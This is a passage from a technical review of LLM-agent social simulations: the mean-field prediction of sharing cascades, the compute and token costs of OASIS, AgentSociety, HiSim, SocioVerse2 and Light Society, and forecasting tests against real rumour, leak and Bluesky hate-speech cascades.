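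With the response measured at each *k*, Baumann and Starnini get 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others, so no post passes the condition. The quick estimate goes wrong because *f*(1,*k*) falls as *k* rises, while agents with many contacts contribute most to growth when they do share. Splitting the sum for the gun post shows where the difference arises. The last entry in the "4 or more" row is what remains of the total of 0.79:

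| Contacts of the exposed agent | Contribution to *R* if all share | Quick estimate | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 or more | 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Total | 2.00 | 1.64 | 0.79 |

Agents with one contact contribute nothing, because they have nobody else to pass the post to. Agents with four or more contacts account for over half of the quick estimate but only a tenth of the measured total. This implies that their chance of sharing after one contact has shared averages about 0.06, compared with 0.82 for agents with three contacts.

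With a value of 0.79, a post can still spread widely from a small set of seeds. Each exposure leads on average to 0.79 more, those to 0.62, and so on, for a total of almost five including the first. When many of these chains run at once, two sometimes reach the same agent, which then has two contacts sharing the post instead of one. Baumann and Starnini calculate that the gun post jumps to 73 per cent of the network once about 1.6 per cent of agents are seeds.

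More links don't necessarily help a post spread. On an Erdős–Rényi network with five contacts per agent, the gun post needs a seed of 5.8 per cent of agents, over three times as many as on the sparser network. Agents with two or three contacts readily share this post after seeing one contact share it, and 54 per cent of links lead to such agents in the sparser network, compared with only 12 per cent in the denser one.

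### Calculating the final size

The growth condition doesn't give the final size of a cascade. To calculate that, Baumann and Starnini use a mean-field method from *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (2007). The method uses the average chance that a contact has shared instead of tracking each agent's particular contacts. In an invented example, every agent has three contacts, 5 per cent of agents are seeds, and *f* is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75 when one, two and three contacts have shared.

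Because the program asks again after a NO whenever another contact shares, the calculation first needs the chance that an agent has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so:

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(j,k)\bigr)$$

In the example, *F* is 0.2 after one sharing contact, 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two, and 0.9 after three. If two contacts share in the same round, the program still queries the agent at one sharer and then at two, so the order of events doesn't affect the final result. The process is equivalent to giving each agent a hidden threshold at the start, as in the linear threshold model, except that the thresholds come from measurements and depend on *k*.

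The next step finds *q*, the chance that a contact has shared while the agent itself has not. The contact is either a seed or has been persuaded by its *other* contacts, of which there are *k* − 1. With *s* for the fraction of seeds,

$$q = s + (1-s)\sum_k \frac{k\,p_k}{z}\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-1-m}F(m,k)$$

Since *q* appears on both sides, the program starts with *q* = *s*, calculates the right-hand side, and uses the result as the new *q*, repeating until *q* stops changing. In the example, *q* goes from 5 per cent to 7.0, then 7.7, and settles at 8.3.

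The last step asks what fraction *ρ* of all agents end up sharing. This time all *k* contacts count:

$$\rho = s + (1-s)\sum_k p_k\sum_{m=0}^{k}\binom{k}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-m}F(m,k)$$

In the example, the result is 10 per cent, so the cascade doubles the seed and stops. With a stronger response, *q* may settle at a low value only while the seed is small. Once the seed fraction reaches the tipping point, that low value no longer exists, and *q* climbs until most of the network has shared.

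The method fails unless the second step leaves out one contact. Gleeson and Porter (2017), in *Message-Passing Methods for Complex Contagions*, explain that a post moves outward from the seeds, so the contact that has yet to receive it can't have helped to persuade the agent passing it on. They compared versions using all *k* contacts and *k* − 1 contacts with simulated cascades on networks of 100,000 nodes, where everyone had a threshold of 18 per cent. The version with *k* − 1 closely matched the simulated cascade sizes, but the version with all *k* did not.

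### What the method predicted correctly

To test the predictions, Baumann and Starnini ran full simulations in which the language model made every decision. They used 1,000 agents on three kinds of network: Erdős–Rényi with an average of two contacts per agent, Erdős–Rényi with five, and Barabási–Albert with about six. For each post and network they ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed fractions between 2 and 26 per cent, except for the gun post on the Barabási–Albert network, where they used nine seed fractions.

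The table compares the seed fraction needed to reach half the network. Where it gives a range, the first number is for the post that spread most easily and the second for the one that spread least easily:

| Network | Mean-field prediction | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, two contacts (gun post only) | 1.6% | about 3% |
| Erdős–Rényi, five contacts | 5.8–21.1% | 5.9–20.6% |
| Barabási–Albert | 4.4–13.3% | 5.6–14.7% |

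The method was most accurate on the denser Erdős–Rényi network. It also correctly predicted whether the cascade would grow smoothly with the seed or jump. Baumann and Starnini attribute the gaps between prediction and simulation near the tipping points to the small number of agents, since the theory assumes an infinite network and the jump is less sharp in a finite one. For the gun post on the sparse network, no full simulation used a seed below 2 per cent, so none directly tested the predicted jump at 1.6 per cent.

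On the same networks, they also ran a version that replaced each call to the model with a random draw from *f*. This version should match the full simulation almost perfectly, because the agents have no memory and their prompts differ only in *m*, *k* and the post. It generally did, but the police post spread slightly earlier in the full simulation, as did "Migration must be limited" to a lesser extent. On both Erdős–Rényi networks, the police post's spread was closer to the prediction that ignores *k* than to the one that includes it. One possible cause is sampling error in the few values of *f* that matter most, since small errors grow near a tipping point.

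### What goes wrong when *k* is ignored

Measuring one curve and applying it to every agent would take much less work. Baumann and Starnini tried this by averaging their measured curves over all values of *k* in the network, so that each agent responded only to the fraction of its contacts who had shared.

On the Barabási–Albert network, averaging the response curves gave a badly wrong prediction. Most agents there (71 per cent) have three to five contacts, but the average counted each of the network's 147 values of *k* equally, so the 11 per cent of agents with ten or more contacts received 94 per cent of the weight. For "Migration must be limited," the averaged curve reached a one-half chance of sharing when 20 per cent of contacts had shared, while agents with three to five contacts needed between 37 and 46 per cent. Because the averaged curve gave ordinary agents the response of hubs,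 it predicted that a seed of at most 1 per cent would start a cascade across the whole network. The response measured at each *k* gives tipping points between 4 and 13 per cent.

Better averages help, but only in part. The next table shows the average error in the predicted final size, in percentage points of the network, relative to the prediction that uses every *k*. The averages cover seeds from 0.5 to 30 per cent:

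| Response given to every agent | All networks and posts | Barabási–Albert only |
|---|---|---|
| Average with each *k* counted equally | 14 | 25 |
| Average weighted by number of agents | 9 | 11 |
| Average weighted by number of links | 8 | 9 |
| Response at *k* = 155, applied to the fraction | 34 | 26 |
| Response at *k* = 155, applied to the count | 45 | 59 |

The last two rows are based on a simulated measurement in one large group. If each agent responds to the fraction of its contacts who have shared a post, one sharer among three contacts has about the same effect as 52 among 155, and every post spreads widely from the smallest seed. If each agent responds to the number of sharers, an agent with three contacts can never see enough of them to react, and the post barely spreads beyond the agents who started it.

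To isolate the role of hubs, Baumann and Starnini started with a network where every agent had seven contacts and moved links step by step towards well-connected agents. The error of the simple average was zero on the starting network and rose to between 17 and 30 points as contacts became less evenly distributed.

No standard correction can fix this, because the direction of the error depends on the post. On the sparse network, the averaged curve gave the gun post a 0.45 chance of being shared when one of three contacts had shared it. The measured chance was 0.82, so the cascade prediction was too low by up to 50 points. For the other three posts on the same network, the prediction was too high.

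This problem arises only if the prompt shows how many contacts an agent has. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) also applied one set of measured responses to every agent, on networks of up to 100,000. Their agents met one partner at a time and tried to agree on a word, using a memory of their last five meetings. Sharing one set of responses was reasonable because the prompt never included the number of contacts. Passaro and colleagues then measured what share of agents had to insist on a different word to overturn an established one. On the network with the largest hubs, the median was 3 per cent when these agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had few contacts. Baumann and Starnini always placed the seeds at random in their tests, so their tipping points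 don't apply to a campaign that starts with popular accounts.

### Limits of the evidence

The full simulations show that the calculation can reproduce a network of language-model agents, but Baumann and Starnini did not compare either with people, so the results don't establish that either resembles a human audience. The human evidence they cite is mixed. Among Skype users, the fraction of contacts needed for adoption did not seem to depend on the number of contacts. On Twitter, highly connected users were less likely to share any given message because more messages competed for their attention. The agents had only one post in the prompt, so they did not face this competition.

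The prompt tells agents to maximize engagement and describes sharing as support, which rules out sharing a post to criticize it. The low temperature also affects the probabilities. If the first word decides the answer, the temperature formula from the previous section implies that probabilities of 0.02 and 0.82 at a temperature of 0.3 would be about 0.24 and 0.61 at a temperature of 1. "Migration must be stopped" would then be much closer to the gun post, and the cascades would probably look quite different. One small model and four posts aren't enough to establish how common either pattern is.

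A persona would give each agent its own response function. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how large such differences can be. They told agents on a small Qwen model how many of ten peers believed a claim about the next day's temperature. For a plausible claim, the chance that an agent adopted it reached 50% at 3 believing peers when the peers were experts, and at 9.4 when they were unreliable. Agents described as credulous adopted a claim when a single peer believed it, while those described as hardened never did. A researcher with 20 types of persona would therefore need 20 sets of measurements and an equation that accounts for who follows whom.

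The formula for *F* treats each decision as independent of the last, but an agent that remembers declining a post may decline again for consistency. If agents also exchange free text, they can face too many different situations to list. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by fitting equations to recorded discussions among groups of 32 agents with personas. Given only the initial opinions, the fitted model predicted discussions of new questions better than standard baselines did. But this approach requires running many groups first.

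Real follower networks also contain many groups of mutual friends, which the mean-field method ignores. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's runs with 30 agents, under conditions where spread was uncertain, a belief reached an average of 67 per cent of a tightly clustered network and 43 per cent of a random one with the same number of links. A calculation that ignores clustering could miss such a difference. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) extends the method to networks with triangles of friends, provided that the triangles share no links. Baumann and Starnini have not yet tried this extension on their agents.

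### When measuring is cheaper than simulating

An agent with *k* contacts can see between 1 and *k* sharers, and each case needs 200 queries. If the largest number of contacts is *K* and every smaller number also occurs, one post requires

$$200 \times \frac{K(K+1)}{2} = 100\,K(K+1)$$

queries. For *K* = 155, this is 2.4 million. Baumann and Starnini skipped the eight values of *k* that did not occur and put their total at about two million per post, so roughly eight million for all four. No agent in their Erdős–Rényi networks had more than 18 contacts, and for these alone 34,200 queries per post would have been enough.

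In a full simulation, an agent gets at most one query for each contact who shares. One cascade among 1,000 agents therefore takes at most about 5,000 queries on the denser Erdős–Rényi network and 6,000 on the Barabási–Albert network. If every cascade took the maximum, the measurement would save queries after 7 cascades on the first network and about 330 on the second. Cascades that stop early take fewer queries, so in practice it takes more cascades before the measurement saves any.

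For the 1,200 cascades in the test, measuring clearly takes fewer queries than simulating on the Erdős–Rényi network. Simulating even a post that never spread beyond its seeds would take about 100 queries per cascade at the lowest seed fraction and several hundred at the higher ones, or well over 120,000 in total. On the Barabási–Albert network, measuring takes fewer queries only if the average cascade needs more than about 1,700. For forecasting one post on one hub-dominated network, simulation is the better choice if 50 runs are enough. Measuring is more useful for comparing many networks or seed sizes for the same post. Each new post has to be measured, but the comparisons then need no further queries as long as the networks contain no new values of *k*.

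As a network grows, measuring one agent's responses gains an advantage over simulating cascades only if the network lacks hubs. In an Erdős–Rényi network with five contacts per agent, going from 1,000 agents to a million raises the largest *k* only to about 20, so measurement takes 42,000 queries, while each simulated cascade could take 5 million. In a Barabási–Albert network, the largest *k* grows roughly with the square root of the number of agents, so the same increase in size multiplies the queries needed by about a thousand for both measurement and a simulated cascade.

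Banerjee and Moghaddas reduced the number of queries by reading the answer probabilities directly from an open model, so one query replaces 200. A researcher could also measure only some values of *k* and estimate the rest, though Baumann and Starnini leave open whether the responses are regular enough for this. For the gun post, the chance of sharing after one contact has shared drops from 0.82 for agents with three contacts to an average of about 0.06 for agents with four or more. A smooth estimate between two and ten contacts would miss that drop, so any values left unmeasured should be for agents with many contacts.

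## How many agents to run and what the run costs

In a simulation with a feed, the program calls the model every time an agent becomes active, even if the post under study isn't in that agent's feed. The number of calls therefore depends on how active the agents are and hardly at all on how far the post spreads. For *N* agents with an average activation probability *p*, a run of *T* time steps takes on average

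$$\text{calls} = N \times p \times T$$

Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. They usually charge more for the tokens the model writes than for those in the prompt, so the bill is

$$\text{cost} = \text{calls} \times (\text{input tokens} \times \text{input price} + \text{output tokens} \times \text{output price})$$

### A worked example

If 10,000 agents each have a 10 per cent chance of being active in each of 100 steps, each agent acts about ten times and the run takes about 100,000 calls. With the three-minute steps of OASIS, the run covers five simulated hours.

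Prompt length depends on the simulation's design. In performance tests of AgentSociety, Piao and colleagues recorded about 430 input and 76 output tokens per call. The calls in a housing simulation in SocioVerse2, by Zhang and colleagues, work out to about 1,270 input and 73 output tokens each. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so this estimate assumes round prices of $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. The run then costs about $73 with the shorter prompts ($43 for input and $30 for output) and about $156 with the longer ones.

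A long feed can cost more than everything else in the prompt. Thirty extra posts of 50 tokens each add 1,500 tokens per call, or $150 for the run. Opinion surveys can also double the number of calls, because they often go to every agent, active or not. Asking all 10,000 agents one question every ten steps adds another 100,000 calls. Yang and colleagues surveyed the same 196 agents each time when they compared runs of different sizes. Doing the same in this example would add fewer than 2,000 calls.

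Lengthening the time step doesn't reduce the number of model calls if agents still act as often. If a step covers six minutes instead of three, the run needs half as many steps, but each agent must be active in twice the share of them.

### What OASIS needs for a million agents

Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware pay for chip time instead of tokens. Yang and colleagues measured OASIS at three sizes on A100s, Nvidia chips from 2020, using their polarization experiment. The first three columns of the table are their figures, and the others follow from them:

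| Agents | Hours per step | Chips | Chip-hours per step | Chip-seconds per agent | New posts per 1,000 agents | New comments per 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 60 | 90 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.54 | 52 | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 18 | 27 | 486 | 1.75 | 49 | 97 |

Chip time per agent rises about twelvefold from the smallest run to the largest, although each agent writes about the same amount. The factor could be anywhere from 10 to 16, because the 0.2 hours is a rounded figure. Scaling up a small run's chip time in proportion to the number of agents therefore gives far too low an estimate for a large run.

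Yang and colleagues don't explain the increase, but they name inference speed and the database as things to improve. The recommender may be another cause. It scores posts for each user, so its work grows with the number of users times the number of posts. For new posts alone, that is 6 million user-post pairs per step with 10,000 agents and 48.5 billion with a million, about 8,000 times as many. All three runs used a single chip for the recommender, so the language model's chips may have been idle much of the time.

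Thirty steps with a million agents would take 540 hours, or more than three weeks, and use 14,580 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $29,000. Each step stands for three minutes, so the run would cover only 90 simulated minutes. The same 30 steps with 10,000 agents take 6 hours and cost $24.

A forecasting run also has to finish before the real event does. The million-agent simulation runs 360 times slower than real time. In the much faster rumour replays, 300 agents completed 30 steps in 26 minutes on one chip. That is about 0.17 chip-seconds per agent per step, close to the figure for 10,000 agents, although the replay agents had fewer actions to choose from.

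Newer chips would shorten all these times. Run time also depends on the activation probability, which Yang and colleagues don't state for this test. Agents in the largest run wrote about 146,000 posts and comments per step. In the team's million-agent rumour experiment, the published probabilities activate only about 10,000 agents per step, so that run probably took much less computation.

### What AgentSociety needs for 10,000 agents

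Piao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 through DeepSeek's paid service, so their own 64-core machine only had to run the agents' programs and the simulated city. With 10,000 agents spread over 8 parallel processes, one round of interactions took 95 minutes. It took 24 minutes with 16 processes and under 8 minutes with 32.

The agents made about 54,000 calls in each test. It's unclear from the paper whether this count covers one round or all five, so the cost per round is uncertain by a factor of five. At the prices assumed above, 54,000 calls cost about $40.

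In AgentSociety's test with 32 processes, ten times as many agents took 10.6 times as long (459 seconds instead of 43), so the time per agent hardly rose. This fits the explanation suggested for OASIS, because AgentSociety has no recommender that compares every user with every post. But the test stopped at 10,000 agents, the smallest number in the OASIS table.

Waiting for the language model took up most of the running time. The average call took between 3.5 and 53 seconds in the tests with 10,000 agents, while a request to the simulated city took about 0.03 seconds. Piao and colleagues ran these tests between 5 and 7 a.m., when the service was less busy, so a run during the day could be slower.

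This difference in speed also matters when interpreting the paper's headline figure of 5 million interactions, because nearly all of them are requests to the city simulator, which don't need a language model.

### Rules for ordinary users

A hybrid simulation uses the language model only for the most important users. Zhang and colleagues' HiSim does this for three American protest movements. It has 1,000 users taken from real participants, and the language model runs the 300 most influential and active. The other 700, which are the agents listed for HiSim in the earlier table of platforms, follow rules. Each consists of little more than a number representing its attitude, which a formula moves towards or away from the attitudes of others.

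To connect the two groups, the program gives each model-run user a copy inside the rule-based part. Whenever the user posts, the program scores the post's stance and sets the copy's attitude to that score. The copy then influences the ordinary users through the formula. The ordinary users have no influence in return, so the model-run opinion leaders never react to them.

One simulation covers a week in 14 steps and takes at most 4,200 decisions by the model, plus any calls needed to score the posts. Adding ordinary users adds almost nothing to the cost of the run until there are millions of them.

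HiSim's developers set the parameters on one week of each movement and tested them on another. They tried five different formulas, and for every formula and movement the simulated attitudes followed the real ones more closely with the 300 model-run users than without them. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real attitudes in the test week. Relative agreement and Lorenz are two of the five formulas:

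| Movement | Best rules-only model | Hybrid, relative agreement | Hybrid, Lorenz |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 0.483 | 0.724 | 0.610 |
| *Roe v. Wade* | 0.733 | 0.427 | 0.758 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.448 | 0.605 | 0.506 |

For *Roe v. Wade*, the choice of formula mattered more than the language model. The hybrid that used the relative agreement formula did much worse than the best model without any language-model agents. The formula that runs most of the users therefore needs as much care as the language-model agents. The test didn't include a run in which the language model controlled all 1,000 users, so it can't show how much accuracy the hybrid loses by using a formula for most of them.

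This kind of hybrid is better for studying average opinion than for studying cascades. Ordinary users in HiSim have attitudes but don't read or reshare posts, and long chains of reshares pass mostly through ordinary users. To simulate cascades, a researcher would have to give these users a sharing rule, such as a response function measured on the language model beforehand.

### One answer for many people

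Similar agents can instead share the model's answers. According to Yang and colleagues' overview, AgentTorch, a simulator from 2024, has 8.4 million agents, but the model answers only for archetypes, such as people of a certain age group or gender. If AgentTorch used six age groups and two genders, there would be 12 archetypes, and each answer would stand for 700,000 agents on average.

If the model returns a probability of acting, the simulation can still make a separate random draw for each person, so people of the same archetype don't all act alike. But they all have the same chance of acting, so no archetype contains the few unusually keen users who can do much of the sharing.

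SocioVerse2 uses a finer version in a simulation of where people in Chicago choose to live. Zhang and colleagues compressed about 2.65 million residents into 19,235 weighted agents of 241 archetypes. Households of the same archetype in the same census tract share one call. The simulation took about 275,000 calls over 15 steps, with 350 million input and 20 million output tokens. At the assumed prices, this would cost $430.

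A decision can take two calls, one on whether the household is content and one on where it should move, so the run would have needed up to 577,000 calls without sharing. Sharing reduced that number by at most about half, because the agents were spread over 781 tracts and few had an exact match nearby. Most of the reduction came from weighting the agents so that each stands for about 138 residents.

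Sharing calls works for housing because all households in a tract have the same schools, prices and neighbours. On a social network, two users of the same age and politics usually follow different accounts and so see different feeds. To share a call between them, the program must either ignore those differences or sort feeds into a few types, such as "no contact has shared" and "three contacts have shared".

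GA-S3, a 2025 simulator, uses a single agent to represent a whole group of similar people, so one decision covers a group of any size. This can be enough to estimate the total attention an event gets. However, the simulation doesn't record who reshared from whom within a group, so researchers can't measure the depth or structural virality of a cascade there.

### How Light Society reaches a billion agents

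Light Society, the simulator of Guan and colleagues, has the largest number of agents in the field. Each agent agrees with, disagrees with or is neutral about a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". The best-connected 20 per cent are influencers. In each of 100 rounds, a random 1 per cent of the influencers try to persuade all the ordinary agents linked to them.

Guan and colleagues ran a language model only before this process began. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash simulate about 400,000 conversations per topic. Each prompt contained the profiles and opinions of an influencer and a listener, and Gemini returned the listener's opinion after the conversation. The researchers then trained a small neural network, called a surrogate, to predict these answers.

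Since there are only 10,000 profiles, the surrogate can compute every possible case in advance. The 10,000 × 10,000 pairs of profiles and 3 × 3 pairs of opinions make 900 million cases. The program stores the answers in a table, so each simulated conversation takes one lookup. The table contains 2,250 surrogate answers for each answer from Gemini. With prompts as short as AgentSociety's, the 400,000 calls to Gemini would cost about $290 at the assumed prices.

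The table leaves out the text of a post, memory and how many contacts already agree, so two listeners with the same profile and opinion always react identically to the same kind of influencer. Ordinary agents never persuade anyone, so information can't travel along a chain of them. An influencer acts only once per run on average, so the many rounds don't amount to a long discussion. Each new statement needs another 400,000 calls and a new surrogate.

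The surrogate also makes mistakes. Guan and colleagues compared five types of surrogate on the unemployment topic, choosing for each the version that best predicted individual answers. The share of conversations in which a listener changed opinion was off by 8.6 percentage points for the best type and 19.4 for the worst. Accuracy on individual answers was a poor guide to this error. For a statement about a city on Mars, two versions of the same surrogate had nearly equal accuracy (0.843 and 0.835), but the first was off by 7.1 points and the second by 2.5. They therefore used both measures to choose the final surrogate.

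They also ran a network of 10,000 agents with the surrogate making none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the decisions, and the opinion curves had similar shapes. This supports substituting the surrogate for Gemini, but it is not evidence that either behaves like people.

### The decisions behind each headline number

| Simulation | Headline number | Separate decisions by the language model |
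|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 1 million agents | One per active agent and step |
| AgentSociety | 10,000 agents | About 54,000 calls in the performance test |
| HiSim | 1,000 users | At most 300 per step, or 4,200 in all |
| SocioVerse2, Chicago | 19,235 agents for 2.65 million residents | About 275,000 calls over 15 steps |
| AgentTorch | 8.4 million agents | One per archetype and situation |
| Light Society | 1 billion agents | About 400,000 per topic, all before the run |

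By this count, the simulation with a billion agents used less than 1.5 times as many calls as the one with 19,235. A reader comparing two simulations should check how many calls each one made and how many different prompts those calls contained.

### Does a larger run behave more like people?

Yang and colleagues argue that scale matters for realism and offer two comparisons as evidence. In the first, groups of 196, 10,196 and 100,196 agents discussed whether Helen, a successful writer of popular westerns, should risk writing a more ambitious novel. After 30 steps, the researchers collected advice from the same 196 agents in each run. The advice was more varied with 10,196 agents than with 196, and a GPT model rated it more helpful. The rating rose again with 100,196 agents.

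Neither result measures how closely the agents resemble people. The rating prompt presented the texts as answers from two AI assistants, to be judged on qualities such as completeness, politeness and references to reliable sources. Real posts on X often lack all of these, so a higher rating could mean that the agents had become less realistic. More variety would be an improvement if the small run had too little, but showing that would require human answers to the same question. The larger runs also gave the 196 agents far more posts to draw on. To separate the effect of more text from that of more agents, a researcher could keep the small population and add ready-made posts to its feed.

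The second comparison concerns the herd effect on false statements, which appeared with 10,000 agents but not with 100. Here the number of posts grew with the number of agents, from 219 to 21,919. In each step, one agent in ten was active and read five posts, so each post had about seven readers on average in both runs.

The number of comments did grow, and the small run had so few that it could have missed an equally strong effect. There were also no human comments for comparison. The experiment that compared agents with human voters used only one number of agents, so it can't show whether adding more helps.

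Guan and colleagues report a similar pattern in a trust game, in which an agent decides how much of $10 to send to a stranger. Young agents sent more than old ones, and the difference became clearer as the population grew. But quadrupling the number of agents only halves the random error of an average; it doesn't correct errors in how the model portrays young people. If the model exaggerates the age difference, a larger run will estimate the exaggerated difference more precisely.

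SocioVerse2 includes one test of size against real data, though it has no social network. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to answer a monthly consumer confidence survey for 5,000 simulated American households, then used statistical weighting to extend the answers to a larger population. Increasing that population from 25,000 to 250,000 households cut the average error against the official index from 6.10 points to 1.72. Doubling it to 500,000 cut the error only to 1.70. The 5,000 core households stayed the same, so the gain came from the statistical expansion and not from more simulated people talking to one another.

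### One large run or many small ones

A larger population makes averages over agents more precise, but each run still produces only one cascade for the post under study. The post may fail by chance, for example because an influential account happens to be inactive in the first few steps, and only repeated runs can show how often that happens. If the post spreads widely in half the runs, the standard error of that proportion is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 16 with ten.

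Light Society shows that precision can be of little use when the set-up is uncertain. Guan and colleagues repeated the billion-agent simulation five times with different random numbers. The share of agents holding each opinion varied between runs by at most 0.006 per cent of its average. Changes to the set-up had much larger effects. Switching the language of the conversations from Chinese to French reduced the share of listeners who changed their opinion about short videos from 30 to 25 per cent. In a separate experiment with 1,000 agents, sceptics made up 33 to 39 per cent of the population on networks with few links and 49 to 64 per cent on networks with many.

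The chip time for 30 steps of OASIS with a million agents is enough for 1,215 runs with 10,000 agents. If the models need about the same chip time, that would cover three models, four prompt wordings and two networks, with 50 runs of each combination. The same chip time could instead replay all 198 rumours about a hundred times, if each replay had 300 users and ran for 50 steps. Unlike the million-agent run, those replays can be compared with real cascades.

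Very small runs can waste hardware. In the experiment with false statements, OASIS used four chips at every size. A 30-step run took about 30 chip-hours with 10,000 agents and 1.7 with 1,000, so ten of the smaller runs produced nearly as many comments as one large run in a little over half the chip time. A hundred runs with 100 agents would have taken 66 chip-hours, because only about ten agents are active per step, too few to keep four chips busy. Running several small simulations at once on the same chips would avoid most of this waste.

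Some questions need many agents. A network of 1,000 can't contain an account with 100,000 followers, and an action that one user in 50,000 takes will rarely occur in it. A cascade can also end early in a small network because it runs out of users to reach. To check for this, a researcher can run the same simulation with 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 agents, keeping the number of links per agent and the number of posts per feed the same. If the fraction of users reached and the depth of the cascades don't change between 3,000 and 10,000 agents, the rest of the budget is better spent on repeated runs.

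## Forecasting how far a post will spread

A forecast of a post's reach has to be a number that can be compared with the post's actual reach. In OASIS, Yang and colleagues made this comparison for 198 rumours from Twitter15 and Twitter16, two public rumour-detection datasets. The rumours fall into nine categories, including business, education and politics, and each involved between 100 and 700 users.

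### What an error of 30 per cent means

Yang and colleagues compared the whole course of each cascade over its first 150 minutes. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the size, depth or breadth at minute *i*, and *n* is the last minute of the run, the error is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{y_n^{\text{real}}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i^{\text{sim}}-y_i^{\text{real}}\right)^2}$$

OASIS had a normalized root-mean-square error of about 30 per cent, averaged across size, breadth and depth. The root-mean-square error is a typical gap between the simulated and real curves, with large gaps counting more than small ones. Dividing it by the real final value makes rumours of different sizes comparable. If a rumour reaches 200 users in 150 minutes, a 30 per cent error in size means the simulated count is typically off by about 60.

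An error of 30 per cent is hard to judge without a baseline. If a real cascade grew steadily from 0 to 200 users, a constant forecast of 100 users would have an error of 29 per cent, and a forecast of no spread would have an error of 58 per cent. Real cascades don't grow this evenly, so a better baseline would be the average growth curve of other rumours. Yang and colleagues compared OASIS only with altered versions of itself, such as one that used a different language model or one without the recommender.

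Dividing the error by the final number of users also hides early mistakes. If the real rumour has reached 20 users after ten minutes and the simulated one has reached 60, the simulation is wrong by a factor of three. But the gap of 40 users is only 20 per cent of the final total of 200. Someone deciding at that point whether to answer the rumour would care more about the factor of three.

### A population of people who had already shared

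The replays copied only accounts from the recorded cascades, so each simulation started with the list of people who would share and predicted only when they shared and through whom.

The replays also can't show whether agents share too readily. Suppose 30,000 people saw a rumour and 300 of them, or 1 per cent, reshared it. If each agent shares with a probability of 20 per cent, a simulation of all 30,000 would produce about 6,000 sharers, twenty times the real number. A simulation of only the 300 real sharers can't produce more than 300, and agents that share too readily might fit the real curve better. A fairer replay would add a sample of followers who saw the rumour and ignored it.

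The follow lists may also leak information about how far a rumour spread. The rumours date from 2016 or earlier, and the team collected the lists years later. Some of the links may have formed after the rumour spread, and a few may have formed because of it.

All 198 rumours in the replays had reached at least 100 users. Most posts never reach that many, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which ones will. The replays therefore can't show whether OASIS would correctly predict that a post won't spread widely.

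### MIDSim against classical models

Liu and colleagues did include classical baselines when they tested MIDSim on the ICLR reviewer leak. They compared its forecasts of total volume with those of seven models from the independent cascade and linear threshold families. The errors below are percentages of the real volume. IC-M is a variant of the independent cascade model:

| Platform | Recorded propagations | MIDSim with Qwen2.5 14B | MIDSim with Llama 3.1 8B | IC-M |
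|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 114 | 4.7% | 7.0% | 59.3% |
| RedNote | 1,257 | 3.7% | 2.2% | 83.5% |
| X | 1,674 | 2.4% | 3.1% | 92.8% |

MIDSim had the smallest error on every platform, but IC-M was not always the strongest competitor. On X, a threshold model called F-TM was off by 22 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the plain independent cascade model.

The classical models were unlikely to do well in this test, however, because they could pass the story only along follow links, which are very sparse in the RedNote sample. Users with no link to the story could not receive it at any sharing probability. Liu and colleagues also left the models at standard settings, in which the chance of passing a post along a link is one divided by the receiver's number of incoming links. They could have tested what the language model contributes by giving a simple sharing rule the same recommendations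 that MIDSim's agents received.

In MIDSim, active agents always saw posts from followed accounts on Weibo and RedNote, but on X the probability was only 0.055. The paper doesn't explain this unusually specific value. If the team adjusted it until the simulated volume on X matched the real volume, the 2.4 per cent error measures how well MIDSim can fit a known result, and the error on a new story might be much larger. The simulated users were again people who had taken part in the real event.

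The leak began on 27 November 2025, more than a year after both language models were released, so neither model's training data could have included it. But a simulation can predict the correct volume and still get the reactions wrong. Under one RedNote post, the agents' comments were mostly supportive or neutral and lacked some of the opposing views that real users had expressed.

### Hateful posts on Bluesky, where a simple rule wins

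*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) tested the simple models more fairly. Its data come from Bluesky, an open platform similar to X, from January to April 2026. They include three widely shared hateful posts, one each against trans people, Muslims and diversity programmes, and a harmless post about entertainment. The hateful cascades have between 2,241 and 2,929 users, and the harmless one has 3,919.

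In the full simulator, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives a user's profile, the number of followed accounts that have already shared, and the text of the post. It returns a probability of resharing, and the program makes a random draw to decide whether the user reshares. Huang first asked the model to play the user and make the decision itself, but it often refused to share hateful posts, so only 0 to 5 per cent of agents passed them on, compared with 92 per cent for the harmless post. A forecaster who overlooked these refusals would conclude that hate speech hardly spreads.

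None of the simulators could forecast the size of the hateful cascades. They all ran on the follow links among the recorded users, and these links were too sparse. Even when every user who saw a post was certain to share it, the independent cascade model reached only 8, 15 and 24 per cent of the real size, against 87 per cent for the harmless post. Huang therefore compared other properties of the cascades. The table shows average errors over the three hateful posts, with lower numbers being better:

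| Simulator | Share of hostile users (points) | Toxicity matching | Structural virality | Share from other communities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: same chance for everyone | 0.67 | 0.039 | 1.06 | 1.99 |
| Rule: chance depends on past toxicity | 0.69 | **0.014** | 1.06 | 2.01 |
| Language model without profiles | **0.33** | 0.171 | **0.57** | 2.04 |
| Language model with profiles, no network information | 1.38 | 0.059 | 0.99 | **1.43** |
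| Full simulator | 1.00 | 0.079 | 0.73 | 1.89 |

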